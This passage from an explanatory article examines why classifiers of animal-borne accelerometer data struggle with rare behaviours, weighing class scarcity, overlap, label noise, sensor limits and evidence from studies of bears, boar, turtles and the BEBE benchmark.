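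A decision tree can miss a rare class if it stops splitting too early or scatters the class's few examples across branches. Many programs let the user set a minimum number of windows per leaf. If the minimum is 20 and a class has five training windows, even the best leaf contains at least 15 windows of other behaviours, so the rare class loses the majority vote and the tree never predicts it. Earlier splits on other features can also send the five windows down different branches, where other behaviours outnumber them.

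The Gini formula itself does not favour the common class. As *Asymmetric Impurity Functions, Class Weighting, and Optimal Splits for Binary Classification Trees* (2019) notes, a group with 80% of one class and 20% of the other is as impure as the reverse. The rare class loses out because few windows benefit from isolating it. *Hellinger Distance Trees for Imbalanced Streams* (2014) uses a criterion without this dependence. If a split sends a share R of the running windows and a share f of the others to one side, the Hellinger distance is

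√[(√R − √f)² + (√(1 − R) − √(1 − f))²].

A perfect split scores √2 at any prevalence.

Trees can be biased towards either the common class or the rare one. In a simulation in *Asymptotic Normality of Infinite Centered Random Forests* (2025), forests underestimated the probability of the rare class on average, though the bias shrank as the trees got deeper. *Challenges learning from imbalanced data using tree-based models* (2024) shows that trees can also be biased towards the rare class, and that a forest's estimate of prevalence changes with the number of features it considers at each split.

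### Five rare examples in a random forest

The random draw that each tree in a forest trains on is usually a bootstrap: it is as large as the training set, but a window can appear several times or not at all. With n windows, of which m belong to the rare class, the chance that a draw misses the whole class is

(1 − m/n)^n ≈ e^(−m).

If the draw is only a fraction q of that size, the chance is about e^(−qm):

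| Independent rare examples (m) | Full-size draw misses all | One-tenth draw misses all |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7% | 61% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 37% |
| 20 | almost never | 14% |
| 50 | almost never | 0.7% |

A tree trained on no examples of running cannot vote for it. With two classes, five examples of running, and each tree trained on a random draw one-tenth the size of the dataset, only about 39% of the trees can vote "running". That is too few for a majority, however distinctive running is. The class needs at least seven examples before more than half of the trees are expected to have been trained on one.

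With full-size draws, almost every tree is trained on at least one of the class's five examples, but often not on all of them. A draw contains 3.2 of the five on average, and 26% of draws contain two or fewer.

If the class has 50 windows from five bouts, a full-size draw will almost always include windows from all five. The trees then learn from the same bouts and may agree with each other, even though the evidence comes from only five bouts.

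### When one split is enough

With a strong signal, a tree can learn a rare class from very few examples. An example is a training set of 500 windows, five of them running, with movement intensity as the only feature and s = 6. On average, the highest of the 495 other windows lies about 3.0 standard deviations above the mean of other behaviour, and the lowest running window about 4.8. Separating running from the rest removes all the impurity, so the tree makes that split first. It usually places the boundary midway between those two windows, at about 3.9, close to the best boundary of 3.8. With that boundary, the tree recognises 98% of new running windows and mislabels about one in 20,000 other windows as running.

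With s = 4, the lowest running window is at 2.8 on average, inside the range of the other windows. No single cut separates the training data, so the tree makes further splits to deal with the overlap, and these depend on chance variation in a few windows.

Extra features make such accidents more likely. In a group of five running windows and five others, an irrelevant feature has a 2/252 (0.8%) chance of separating the two perfectly. With 35 independent irrelevant features, the chance that at least one does so is about 24%. A tree that uses this feature classifies its training windows correctly without learning anything about running, so fully grown trees can memorise rare examples too.

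A forest also recognises a behaviour more easily if it stands out in several features. If each split considers 6 of 36 features at random, a single decisive feature is unavailable at five splits in six. If 12 features separate the behaviour equally well, only 7% of splits consider none of them.

### Nearest neighbours and support vector machines

A nearest-neighbour classifier that takes a majority vote among the k most similar training windows cannot find a class with five examples if k is 10 or more, because they can never form a majority. *Sharp error bounds for imbalanced classification* (2023) analyses a version that predicts the rare class whenever its share among the neighbours exceeds its overall share. This works if k times the prevalence is large enough, but at 1% prevalence even 100 neighbours include only one rare window on average. Support vector machines can misclassify rare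 training points when the penalty for errors is low. *Behavioral analysis of support vector machine classifier with Gaussian kernel* (2020) gives an example with ten common and five rare training points that a straight line could separate. One low penalty left two rare points on the wrong side of the boundary, and a lower one left all five there. *Cost-Sensitive Support Vector Machines* (2012) reports that the boundary shifts towards the rare class when that class has too few examples near where the boundary should be.

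### Which failures the two families share

Networks and trees share two of these problems, but the others come from the way each one trains:

| Failure | Neural networks | Trees and forests | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common classes dominate training | Early in training | At the first splits | Low prevalence |
| Classifier memorises rare examples | Yes | Yes, if trees grow fully | Low class count, weak signal |
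| Recall falls before it rises | Yes | No | Low prevalence, noisy batches |
| Rare classes merge in the last layer | Yes, with strong penalties | No | Low prevalence |
| Class is too small for its own leaf | No | Yes | Low class count |
| Class is missing from the sample | For one batch at a time | For good, in that tree | Low class count |

A strong signal helps most against the first three and not at all against the last two, because a tree can't use a signal that is missing from its draw or that it can't give a leaf to. A forest with small draws or large leaves can therefore miss a behaviour that a single cut would identify. Using larger draws and smaller leaves may be enough to recover it.

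## What makes a rare class's signal strong or weak

A behaviour's signal strength depends on how the animal moves, which other behaviours are on the list, how researchers define and label the behaviour, and what the sensor records.

### Overlap with a common class

Cows lower their heads both to drink and to graze, so a collar sits at much the same angle during both. Only smaller differences remain, such as the jerk of the head as a cow tears off grass. Cows also graze for much longer than they drink, so an ambiguous window probably comes from grazing.

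In *Toward Optimal Sampling Rate Selection and Unbiased Classification*, Mao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cite a neural network for cattle that was 97.75% accurate overall but recognised only 48% of drinking. They attribute this to drinking making up only about 5% of the data. But at that prevalence, the best classifier would find 90% of drinking if s were 4. A recall of 48% suggests that s was only about 2.4, unless the network had too few examples to learn from.

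Prati and colleagues (2004) varied overlap and imbalance separately, in an experiment that Mercier and colleagues (2018) describe in *Analysing the Footprint of Classifiers in Overlapped and Imbalanced Contexts*. They generated two clusters of points with five features, placed the centres one to nine standard deviations apart, and trained a decision tree on different mixtures of the two. Santos, Abreu and colleagues (2021), in *On the joint-effect of Class Imbalance and Overlap*, list some of the resulting ROC areas:

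| Imbalance | Centres 1 standard deviation apart | Centres 3 standard deviations apart |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | 0.91 | 0.999 |
| 9 to 1 | 0.87 | 0.996 |

Greater imbalance lowered performance by four points when the clusters overlapped and had almost no effect when they didn't. The distances between clusters probably apply to each feature separately, because a total separation of s = 1 would limit the area under the ROC curve to 0.76. A separation of one standard deviation on each of five features gives s = √5 ≈ 2.2 and a maximum area of 0.94.

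The imbalance that matters is the one in the region where the classes overlap. In experiments by García and colleagues, the common class always had four times as many examples as the rare one and was spread over a range from 0 to 100, while the rare class occupied only the upper end. When the rare class filled the range from 75 to 100, the two classes were equally dense there, and a decision tree found about 40% of the rare examples. When the same number of rare examples filled only 95 to 100, they were five times as dense as the common ones, and the tree found all of them. By the same logic, only the grazing windows that look like drinking should make drinking harder to recognise, however many other grazing windows there are.

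Vuttipittayamongkol, Elyan and Petrovski write in *On the class overlap problem in imbalanced data classification* that the literature shows overlap does more harm than imbalance. Which does more harm depends on the amounts of overlap and imbalance being compared. In the Gaussian model, at s = 4 and 1% prevalence, reducing s to 3 lowers the best classifier's recall from 0.80 to 0.49. Keeping s at 4 and making the class ten times rarer lowers it to 0.61.

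### Several sub-types under one label

A class called "scratching" might include scratching with a hind leg, rubbing against a tree and rolling on the ground. Weiss distinguishes rare classes from rare cases, which are infrequent sub-types within a class. A common class can contain rare cases, such as resting in an unusual posture, but every sub-type of a very rare class is a rare case.

Suppose a class makes up 1% of the data and consists of five equally common sub-types, each with s = 4 but in a different direction from the common class. The classifier has to separate each sub-type from the common class individually, at a prevalence of 0.2%. The best possible recall falls from 0.80 to 0.67, and 100 training windows provide only 20 for each sub-type.

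The distance between class means can also be misleading. If an animal turns its head to the left in half of the windows of a class and to the right in the other half, the average is a head facing forwards, as in resting. The distance between the means is then zero, although a classifier with two cuts could easily separate the classes, which a single straight boundary can't do. In one set of artificial tasks with a rare class in five patches, linear discriminant analysis found none of the rare examples at an imbalance of 4 to 1, while a support vector machine with a curved boundary found 90%.

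Small sub-types tend to produce small disjuncts, which are rules or decision-tree leaves that cover few training examples. In thirty real datasets, Weiss found that errors were often heavily concentrated in the smaller disjuncts. With two equally common classes, a leaf needs at least seven training examples, all of the same class, to be significant at the 99% level. The probability that they would all belong to that class by chance is 0.8% for seven examples (0.5⁷) and 1.6% for six (0.5⁶). But removing all small disjuncts increases the overall error rate, because some of them represent real sub-types.

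The 125 artificial tasks of Japkowicz can be seen as a test of this kind of variety. Each task divided the line from 0 to 1 into equal intervals that alternated between the two classes. The simplest tasks had two intervals and the most complex had 32, so the rare class had between 1 and 16 separate patches. The numbers of rare examples at the highest imbalance, 16 to 1, follow from the design:

| Patches of the rare class | Smallest training set | Largest training set |
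|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 in the patch | 156 in the patch |
| 16 | 1 per patch | 10 per patch |

More complexity therefore also meant fewer examples per patch. But Japkowicz found that larger training sets didn't reduce the harm from imbalance, as they should have if that were the whole explanation. She concluded that the class proportions matter rather than the size of the training set. The evidence for this is weak, because the results varied a lot between runs and the network had at most 16 hidden units, which may be too few for 31 boundaries.

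Japkowicz and Stephen (2002) extended the study of complexity, training set size and imbalance to decision trees and support vector machines. In *Class Imbalances versus Small Disjuncts* (2004), Jo and Japkowicz attributed more of the problem to small disjuncts than to imbalance itself.

Later experiments by Stefanowski, which Santos and colleagues summarise, varied three properties in turn. The table gives a decision tree's recall of the rare class, depending on how many of its examples were borderline, meaning close to the common class:

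| Patches | Imbalance | No borderline examples | 10% borderline | 20% borderline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 to 1 | 96% | 91% | 85% |
| 3 | 9 to 1 | 94% | 90% | 75% |
| 5 | 5 to 1 | 96% | 87% | 76% |
| 5 | 9 to 1 | 90% | 81% | 66% |

Compared with the first cell, greater imbalance alone lowers the score by 2 points, having more patches does not lower it, and borderline examples lower it by 11. All three together lower it by 30 points, which is more than the sum of their separate effects.

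### Wrong labels and mixed windows

Even a low rate of labelling errors can badly weaken a rare class's signal. Suppose an observer labels 10,000 windows, 100 of them running, and mislabels 1% of the running windows as other behaviour and 1% of the other windows as running. The observer then labels 198 windows as running, and half of those labels are wrong. If the test data have the same errors, even a perfect classifier gets a measured recall of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.66.

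Real mistakes are less random than this, but small sub-types are still the most vulnerable. In an invented example by Weiss, four mislabelled points don't affect how a classifier learns a large sub-type, while two are enough to make it miss a small one.

Many errors occur where one behaviour changes into another. Harvey-Carroll, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Using accelerometers for tracking loggerhead and green sea turtle behaviour*, removed the first and last second of every behaviour because the video and sensor clocks might not match exactly. This trimming removes a third of a six-second run but hardly affects a ten-minute rest.

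Windows that contain more than one behaviour have a similar effect. If a bout lasts D seconds and each window of L seconds gets the label of the behaviour that fills most of it, the share of the bout's windows that contain nothing else is on average

(D − L) / D,

as long as L is no longer than D. For a six-second run, this is 83% with one-second windows, 50% with three-second windows and zero with six-second windows. With 30-second windows, no window would get the label "running" at all. An hour of resting produces almost only pure windows with any of these lengths.

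### What the sensor can pick up

An accelerometer provides three main kinds of evidence. Amplitude, the size of the movements, separates running from resting. Posture can separate lying on one side from standing, because the sensor also registers gravity and therefore tilt. Rhythm can separate two gaits of similar intensity. A rare behaviour that differs from common ones in any of these can have a strong signal, but only if the sensor is in the right place and records in enough detail.

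The effect of sensor position depends on the behaviour. Harvey-Carroll and colleagues put one accelerometer near the front of each turtle's shell and another further back. The second gave better overall accuracy for both species. In loggerhead turtles, however, position made a significant difference for only two behaviours, scratching and being stuck, and the effects were opposite.

A sensor that samples r times per second can only represent rhythms slower than r/2 cycles per second. The brown bears' collars took eight readings per second, so their limit was four cycles per second. Faster movements appear in the data as slower ones.

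Mao and colleagues trained a network on 42,943 two-second windows from five goats at three sampling rates. It recognised running best at 50 readings per second, grazing and walking at 25, and trotting and standing at 12.5. They suggest that low rates lose the peaks that distinguish running from trotting, while high rates add noise to behaviours that 12.5 readings per second already capture. Trotting made up only 0.44% of the data, about 190 windows, so its apparent best rate could be partly due to chance.

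They then built a network that combines all three rates. Together with a change to the last layer that pushes the classes apart, combining the rates raised F1 from 82.4% to 87.2%, but without that change it lowered F1 from 81.9% to 79.1%.

The turtles' results depended much less on the sampling rate. Overall accuracy was the same at 2 readings per second as at 100, and the rate significantly affected only two loggerhead behaviours, again in opposite directions. Turtles swim slowly, so their movements may have few fast rhythms for a low rate to miss, but an overall score can also hide a loss in a rare class.

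Longer windows make it easier to measure a rhythm. A window of L seconds can separate two rhythms if they differ by at least about 1/L cycles per second, so a two-second window can distinguish 2 strides per second from 2.5 but not reliably from 2.2. But longer windows are also more likely to contain more than one behaviour, and they lose short behaviours. Harvey-Carroll and colleagues found that two-second windows gave higher accuracy than one-second windows. However, the longer windows also reduced the number of behaviours from ten to eight in loggerheads and from six to five in green turtles, which makes the task easier. Breathing in loggerheads was one of the behaviours too short for the longer windows.

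### When part of a class is missing from the data

A class can have a strong signal in the field and a weaker one in the training data if the recordings leave out part of it. Hosseininasab and Shugan (2026), in *Learning Under Localized Minority Imbalance*, study what happens when the chance of recording a rare example depends on its features. Let o₁(x) be the chance that the dataset includes a rare example with features x, and o₀(x) the same for a common example. Then

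observed odds of the rare class at x = true odds × o₁(x) / o₀(x).

If the last ratio is the same everywhere, shifting the decision threshold corrects for it. But suppose a camera films half of a bear's running on open ground and only a twentieth among trees, while filming all of its other behaviour in both places. The odds of running in the footage are then half what they should be on open ground and a twentieth of what they should be among trees. If running produces a different signal among trees than on open ground, no single threshold corrects both errors.

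Hosseininasab and Shugan simulated gaps in training data by deleting 95% of one class in each of eight datasets, mostly examples with low values of a randomly chosen feature. They tested five kinds of classifier on data without deletions. In the well-recorded regions, classifiers trained on the damaged data did better than those trained on the full data, but they did considerably worse overall. When the test data had the same gaps as the training data, classifiers that had adapted to the gaps scored better.

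The paper's method trains several classifiers, each on all the rare examples but on common examples from only one region, and averages their predictions. It did best when the deletions depended on a feature, while existing methods did best when the deletions were random. The datasets' sizes suggest that their rare classes had already been padded with synthetic examples. For instance, the original abalone dataset has 32 rare examples, but the balanced version has 6,626 examples in total. The supposedly unbiased tests may therefore be largely artificial.

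Hosseininasab and Shugan also prove that nobody can detect the problem from the observed data alone. Rare examples may be missing from a region because the behaviour doesn't occur there or because nobody recorded it. Distinguishing the two requires knowing how the data were collected or filming more running among trees.

### Counting independent examples

Two windows that show the same behaviour are independent examples of it if seeing one doesn't help us predict the other beyond what the behaviour itself lets us predict. Windows from the same bout usually share the same ground and speed, and windows from the same animal share its gait and the fit of its collar.

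Survey statisticians use a formula that also works here. If m windows come from equal groups of b windows each, they are worth about

m_eff = m / (1 + (b − 1)ρ)

independent windows. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation that lies between groups. It is 0 if windows from the same group are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they are identical. Applied to the bears' 148 running windows, with invented values of ρ, the formula gives:

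| Source of the windows | Windows | Groups | ρ | Independent windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouts of two windows | 148 | 74 | 0.5 | 99 |
| Two bears | 148 | 2 | 0.1 | 18 |
| Two bears, filmed ten times as long | 1,480 | 2 | 0.1 | 20 |
| Ten bears | 148 | 10 | 0.1 | 62 |

The result can't exceed the number of groups divided by ρ, however long the filming lasts. For two bears, that limit is 20. Filming more bears helps far more than filming the same bears for longer.

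To make this count, a researcher can discard overlapping windows and group the rest into bouts, treating runs separated by only a second or two as one bout. Comparing how much the main features vary within and between bouts then gives ρ. Repeating the calculation with animals instead of bouts gives a second, usually lower, count. The count by bouts matters for recognising new bouts in the same animals, and the count by animals matters for recognising the behaviour in new animals.

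With only two or three animals, any estimate of ρ is very unreliable, so it is safer to report the numbers of windows, bouts and animals. Harvey-Carroll and colleagues excluded behaviours seen in three or fewer turtles, however many windows each behaviour had. But they split the windows at random for their final test, so the test doesn't show how well the classifier recognises the remaining behaviours in a new turtle.

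### Estimating signal strength from a pilot study

Before collecting more data, researchers can use a small pilot dataset to check whether a behaviour has a weak signal or just too few examples. One way is to calculate the Mahalanobis distance between the rare class and each of the other classes. The classifier is most likely to confuse the rare class with the class closest to it.

This estimate is too high when there are few examples, because random differences between the class averages look like signal. Even if the variation within each class is known exactly, the squared distance is on average too large by

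d (1/m + 1/m₀),

where d is the number of features and m and m₀ are the numbers of independent examples in the two classes. With 36 features and ten examples of the rare class, a behaviour with no signal at all would appear to have s ≈ 1.9. Subtracting this term removes the bias but not the noise. The distance also misses classes whose sub-types lie on opposite sides of a common class. Santos and colleagues suggest that overlap takes several forms, which different measures capture.

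Nearest-neighbour agreement can detect separate sub-types. For each window of the rare class, we find the most similar windows in the dataset and count how many have the same label. To avoid leakage, the neighbours should come from other animals, or at least other bouts. Randomly discarding windows from the common classes until all classes are the same size also helps, because otherwise few of the possible neighbours belong to the rare class.

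Agreement well above 50% then suggests a real signal. Low agreement is harder to interpret. If a behaviour has five sub-types and the pilot contains one bout of each, no window has a close match in another bout, even if every sub-type is distinctive. Irrelevant features can also hide a signal by making all windows look about equally far apart.

A third option is to train a classifier on the pilot data, test it on animals left out of training and look at the confusion matrix. If the classifier labels most drinking as grazing, a sensor that registers swallowing may help more than another month of recording. But low recall could also come from too few training examples, and with ten test windows the recall estimate is very uncertain.

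Cutting a common class down to the same number of bouts and animals as the rare one can separate these explanations. If a classifier trained on ten bouts each of walking and drinking recognises only walking, drinking probably has the weaker signal. If it recognises neither, ten bouts may be too few for both. If recall for drinking rises clearly when the classifier is trained on all of the drinking bouts instead of half, more bouts will probably help. If recall stays flat, the signal may be too weak, although a pilot with a few bouts can miss a slow improvement.

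## Evidence from animal-borne sensors

*Six decades of animal accelerometry* (2026) reports that 361 publications applied machine learning to accelerometer data from 182 animal species between 2003 and 2021. Most such studies cover one species or a few related ones, and each has its own sensors, list of behaviours and way of testing. If a rare behaviour scores well in one study and badly in another, any of these differences could be the reason. Hoffman and colleagues built their benchmark so that researchers could compare methods across species under the same test.

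### Nine datasets under one test

The Bio-logger Ethogram Benchmark, or BEBE, holds 1,654 hours of recordings from 149 individuals. A bio-logger is a sensor that an animal carries, and an ethogram is a list of its behaviours. Only about 530 of those hours have labels:

| Dataset | Animals | Classes | Labelled hours | Sensors besides the accelerometer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 30 | 6 | 4.2 | Gyroscope |
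| Rattlesnakes | 13 | 2 | 30.9 | None |
| Polar bears | 5 | 10 | 196.1 | Salt-water contact |
| Dogs | 45 | 11 | 16.9 | Gyroscope, second sensor unit |
| Humpback whales | 8 | 4 | 114.1 | Depth, speed |
| Green turtles | 14 | 7 | 67.8 | Gyroscope, depth |
| Fur seals and sea lions | 12 | 4 | 11.6 | Depth |
| Black-tailed gulls | 11 | 3 | 85.0 | None |
| Carrion crows | 11 | 2 | 3.4 | None |

Pouncing in polar bears, the smallest class, makes up only 0.1% of its dataset, but that is still about 12 minutes because the dataset is so large. In the dog dataset, 12 minutes would be 1.2%.

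Hoffman and colleagues divided each dataset into five folds of whole animals. They used the first fold to choose the classifiers' settings and tested on the other four in turn, so every score comes from animals the classifier had not trained on. They calculated macro F1 for each test animal and averaged the results.

They also weighted each class's training loss in inverse proportion to its frequency, because this had improved results in early trials. All classes then contribute equally to the average loss, but rare ones still produce noisy updates. For two of the networks, a training batch from the polar bear data covered 68 minutes of recording and contained, on average, less than a second of pouncing.

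The weights also mean that a rare class in BEBE can have a low F1 even if the classifier finds nearly all of it. In the two-class Gaussian model, they move the boundary halfway between the classes. For a class with s = 4 and a prevalence of 1%, this raises recall from 0.80 to 0.98 but lowers F1 from 0.85 to 0.46, because it adds many false positives.

### Deep and classical classifiers

The classical classifiers in BEBE were a random forest, a single decision tree and a linear support vector machine. Hoffman and colleagues tried each with two sets of features, one made up of summary statistics and the other of measures of rhythm. They compared these with three deep classifiers:

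- a convolutional network
- CRNN, which adds a recurrent layer that carries information forwards and backwards along the recording
- harnet, which also has a recurrent layer, but whose convolutional layers had already trained on about 700,000 person-days of unlabelled recordings from human wrists

Deep classifiers had the highest macro F1 on all nine datasets, with harnet first on five and CRNN first on four. On average, the best deep classifier scored 0.072 higher than the best classical one. Deep classifiers also had the highest recall on every dataset, but a random forest had the highest precision on two.

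Part of this lead may come from using more of the recording at once. The summary statistics described at most 16 seconds, while CRNN processed up to 2,048 time steps together, which is almost seven minutes of the whale data. The whales stayed in one behaviour for two minutes on average, so 16 seconds would cover only a fragment of a dive. CRNN also did better across the datasets than the plain convolutional network, which used at most 61 time steps around each moment, or 12 seconds of the whale data. Hoffman and colleagues also point out that features designed for particular behaviours might have helped the classical methods.

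Each tree in the random forest trained on a tenth of the data, but every time step counted as an example. A two-second pounce has 32 time steps, so a tree's draw had only about a 4% chance of missing all of them. Training on a tenth of the data would be a serious handicap for a class with five independent examples.

The advantage of deep classifiers also depends on the amount of data. Training on a quarter of the animals lowered macro F1 by an average of 0.112 for CRNN, 0.069 for the random forest and 0.056 for harnet. CRNN was then no longer appreciably better than the random forest, while harnet had the highest score on all nine datasets. Harnet beat the random forest on most classes, large and small, so its advantage was not specific to rare behaviours.

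Two other studies suggest that a larger network is not always better. In *Animal Behavior Classification via Deep Learning on Embedded Systems*, Arablouei, Wang and colleagues (2021) designed a network with only 175 parameters, small enough to run on a cow's collar. They compared it with two standard deep networks, the smaller of which had several hundred thousand parameters. On one herd, the small network had an overall Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.910, against 0.880 and 0.903 for the large ones. The large networks overfitted regardless of the settings the team chose. On a second herd, all three were within 0.005 of each other. The comparison slightly favours the small network, because the team tuned that network's settings on the same tests used for the reported results.

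Ruf and colleagues found that a random forest correctly labelled 94.8% of windows of wild boar sensor data and a neural network 92.3%. The neural network used precomputed features, so the result is weak evidence about networks that learn their own features.

### Which behaviours scored well

Harnet's F1 scores for individual behaviours were almost equal in some datasets and very unequal in others. They ranged from 0.990 to 0.995 for crows, but from 0.077 to 0.955 for gulls.

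The lowest gull score is almost certainly for foraging, the rare behaviour that the original gull study aimed to detect. The other two classes, flying and being stationary, were common. Foraging also included several different movements, such as dipping at the surface and plunging, so its signal probably varied more.

Two very different classifiers could have an F1 of 0.077. One finds only 4% of foraging but has no false positives. The other finds 80% of foraging but wrongly labels 5% of everything else as foraging, in data where foraging makes up about 0.26% of the total. The second classifier could still be useful for choosing which video to watch.

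Staying at the surface was a small class in the green turtle data, but it scored about as high as swimming, which had many more examples. *Automatic identification of the endangered hawksbill sea turtle behavior using deep learning* (Jeantet, Zondo and colleagues, 2024) lists 22.3 hours of swimming and only 5.7 hours of breathing in a nearly identical set of these recordings. The breathing class apparently includes staying at the surface, so staying at the surface would make up at most about 8% of the data.

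The depth sensor probably explains much of this success. Turtles are at almost zero depth when they breathe or stay at the surface, and usually deeper during the other behaviours. The classifier then only has to use movement to tell breathing from staying at the surface, and acceleration traces vary little between examples of staying at the surface.

Hoffman and colleagues coloured each class in their chart of F1 scores by the average size of its movements, to show what kind of behaviour scores well. But movement size is only one part of a signal. People lying down hardly move, yet their posture clearly distinguishes them from people standing or walking. Depth, which the colouring doesn't show, distinguishes the surface behaviours of turtles.

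Some high scores also depend on how the team chose the labels. For the crows, the team labelled five-second clips by sound. A clip counted as flying if wingbeats filled it or led into the wind noise of soaring. It counted as being in the nest if chicks were begging and there were no wingbeats. All other clips were labelled "unknown" and didn't count in the test. Only 3.4 of the 114.6 hours were clear enough to label, so the near-perfect scores apply only to unambiguous moments. The original whale study used an algorithm to detect feeding lunges, partly from accelerometer data, and then sorted dives by depth, duration and number of lunges. A classifier that receives acceleration and depth can score well by learning these rules.

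Merging and dropping behaviours has a similar effect. The turtle study identified 46 behaviours and kept seven as separate classes, and the seal study grouped 26 into four. In the dog dataset, owners led their dogs through a series of activities. *Refining Accelerometer‐Based Animal Behaviour Classifications With Sequence‐Informed Post‐Processing* (2026), which includes the same dogs in its 15 datasets, describes the dog dataset as the only one where the animals behaved on instruction. Wild animals may perform the same behaviours less cleanly.

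### Four times as many animals

Hoffman and colleagues tested whether more data would help the weaker classes. They trained each classifier on one fold of animals, then on four, and tested it on the same animals both times. Harnet's F1 rose by a median of 0.053 across the 49 behaviour classes. There was no gain for resting dives in whales, and the largest gain, 0.26, was for swimming in polar bears.

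With only five polar bears, each fold contained a single bear, so the gain for swimming came from training on four bears instead of one. The bears' collars could detect salt water, which should give swimming a strong signal, but one bear's data may not have been enough for the classifier to learn to use it.

The behaviours ranked in nearly the same order by F1 with one fold as with four. Across all the classes, the correlation between the two F1 scores was 0.96 for harnet, 0.89 for CRNN and 0.94 for the random forest. Within the two datasets with the most classes, rank correlations were 0.96 to 0.98 for dogs and 0.87 to 0.98 for polar bears. The order was less stable for the six human activities, where the random forest's rank correlation was 0.54.

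This experiment tests scarcity rather than imbalance, because adding whole animals increases the class counts but leaves the class shares in the training data roughly the same. The test data don't change, so the gains must come from better learning rather than from how F1 is calculated.

Signal strength and prevalence could each explain why the behaviours keep the same order of F1 scores as more animals are added to the training data. A behaviour with a strong signal keeps that signal, while a rare behaviour still has fewer training examples than the others, and its low prevalence in the test data still lowers its F1. Researchers could help separate the two effects by keeping all examples of the rare classes and discarding some of the common ones, especially if they compared recall and false positive rates instead of F1.

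A gain can also be small because a behaviour already scores 0.98, or because its signal is weak and its score may be close to the best possible for that sensor. In the Gaussian model with 36 features and a boundary that treats both classes equally, going from 10 to 40 independent examples raises recall from 0.77 to 0.82 for a class with s = 2, and no amount of data could raise it above 0.84. For a class with s = 4, recall rises from 0.965 to 0.974.

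Two training sizes are too few to show where a score will level off. If the gap between a class's score and its best possible score shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the amount of training data, quadrupling the data removes three quarters of the gap. A class that gained 0.053 from that increase could then gain at most another 0.018 from more data. If the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, quadrupling the data removes half of it, and the same class could gain up to another 0.053.

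Several behaviours, such as resting in seals, scored below 0.9 with one fold and improved little with four. Hoffman and colleagues write that this is consistent with a ceiling on performance but doesn't prove one, since more data or another model might still help. They nevertheless think such behaviours are unlikely to become highly recognisable. They recommend labelling a small part of the data first and reconsidering the list of behaviours if some score badly.

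### Running bears and walking boar

A classifier recognised running in brown bears with an F1 of 0.99, even though the behaviour was rare, with a prevalence of 1.1%. Its precision, recall and Matthews correlation coefficient were at least 0.90 for all four behaviours.

Clermont and colleagues validated the classifier with its out-of-bag error. Each tree trains on a random draw that leaves out about a third of the windows, and only the trees that did not train on a window vote on its label. A tree is therefore never tested on its own training windows, but it can be tested on their neighbours. If a run fills two windows, about 63% of the trees that vote on the first have trained on the second. The team did not hold out either of its two captive bears for testing.

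The bear study also made the task easier by using only windows with a single, uninterrupted behaviour. Only walking then closely resembled running. The classifier mistook three running windows for walking and one walking window for running, and never confused running with feeding or resting. For every running window there were 86 windows of other behaviours, but only 12 or 13 of those were walking.

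Some behaviours the team left out, such as playing, fighting and shaking, might look more like running. Together they were nearly as common as running. In the wild bears, the classifier labelled 2% of 23 million windows as running. If the excluded behaviours were as common in the wild and the classifier labelled half of them as running, they would account for about a quarter of those labels.

Some evidence suggests that the classifier's ability to recognise running transferred to wild bears better than its ability to recognise walking. The share of windows labelled as running was similar for most bears, whereas a third of the yearly records had implausibly little walking. The share labelled as walking was only weakly related to how far a bear had travelled that day. But the similar shares of running don't prove that those labels are correct, because nobody filmed the wild bears to check them.

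Walking in wild boar is the opposite case. By observed time it was the second most common behaviour, and the classifier never found it:

| Behaviour | Share of observed time | Test windows | Windows found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 80.9% | 1,017 | 1,013 |
| Walking | 5.9% | 25 | 0 |
| Resting on the chest | 4.1% | 72 | 62 |
| Standing | 4.1% | 32 | 17 |
| Resting on the side | 1.5% | 35 | 33 |
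| Lactating | 1.2% | 17 | 13 |
| Scrubbing | At most 1.3% | 2 | 0 |

Ruf and colleagues report a correlation of 0.76 between how common a behaviour was and its recall. Ranking the behaviours by number of test windows gives a similar correlation, 0.83, but ranking them by observed time gives only about 0.3, because walking moves up to second. Much of the apparent effect of rarity therefore depends on how the boars' time was divided into 30-second windows. With only seven behaviours, any of these correlations is also very uncertain.

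The classifier made 62 errors, and in 46 of them it labelled another behaviour as foraging. Ruf and colleagues attribute its failures on walking and scrubbing to rarity, because the readings varied more during these two behaviours than during any other. A difference in averages does not rule out a weak signal, because readings from different behaviours may still overlap. If the published standard errors refer to one-second readings, average movement intensity was only about 0.2 standard deviations higher in walking than in foraging. Thirty seconds of pure walking would be easier to recognise than one second, but many windows contained both walking and foraging.

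By the same calculation, lactating was only about 0.3 standard deviations above resting on the side. The forest must have used other features besides average intensity to recognise it, or it may have recognised individual bouts. Ruf and colleagues put a random half of the overlapping windows in the training set, so three quarters of the test windows from the middle of a bout would overlap with at least one training window. Only seven of the 13 boars lactated or rested during the recordings, so the score for lactating might be much lower on a new sow. This leakage can't explain the failure on walking, because it would have made walking easier to find.

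### Confusion between two common behaviours

The hawksbill turtle study shows that common behaviours can be hard to recognise too. Jeantet, Zondo and colleagues labelled 69.7 hours of recordings from six turtles, including 38.6 hours of feeding, 19.1 of resting and 7.9 of swimming, but only 2.2 of breathing, 1.0 of gliding and 0.8 of scratching. They trained a convolutional network on three turtles, used a fourth to monitor the training and tested the network on the other two.

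The network labelled some stretches of feeding as resting, although these were the two most common behaviours. The sensors recorded very little movement during these stretches, probably because the turtle was only chewing. Some of the labels may also be wrong, since the turtle usually had its head down and the camera rarely showed whether it was chewing. More hours of the same recordings would not add a signal that the sensors don't pick up.

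A behaviour can also be rare in one dataset and common in another. Feeding made up 55% of the hawksbill recordings but only 2.6% of those from green turtles on the same island. A network trained on green turtles had an F1 of 41% when the team applied it directly to the hawksbills. The difference in class shares may have contributed to this result, although the team had partly balanced the green turtle training data. The two species may also move differently.

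A network trained only on hawksbills, starting from random values, reached an average F1 of 69%. Starting from the green turtle network and then training on hawksbills raised this to 77%, and starting from a network trained on people raised it to 73%. The standard deviation of F1 across 20 runs was 2.8 points with random starting values and 0.35 with the green turtle network. With so few turtles, a single training run can therefore make a method look several points better or worse than it is.

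### Whether scarcity is to blame

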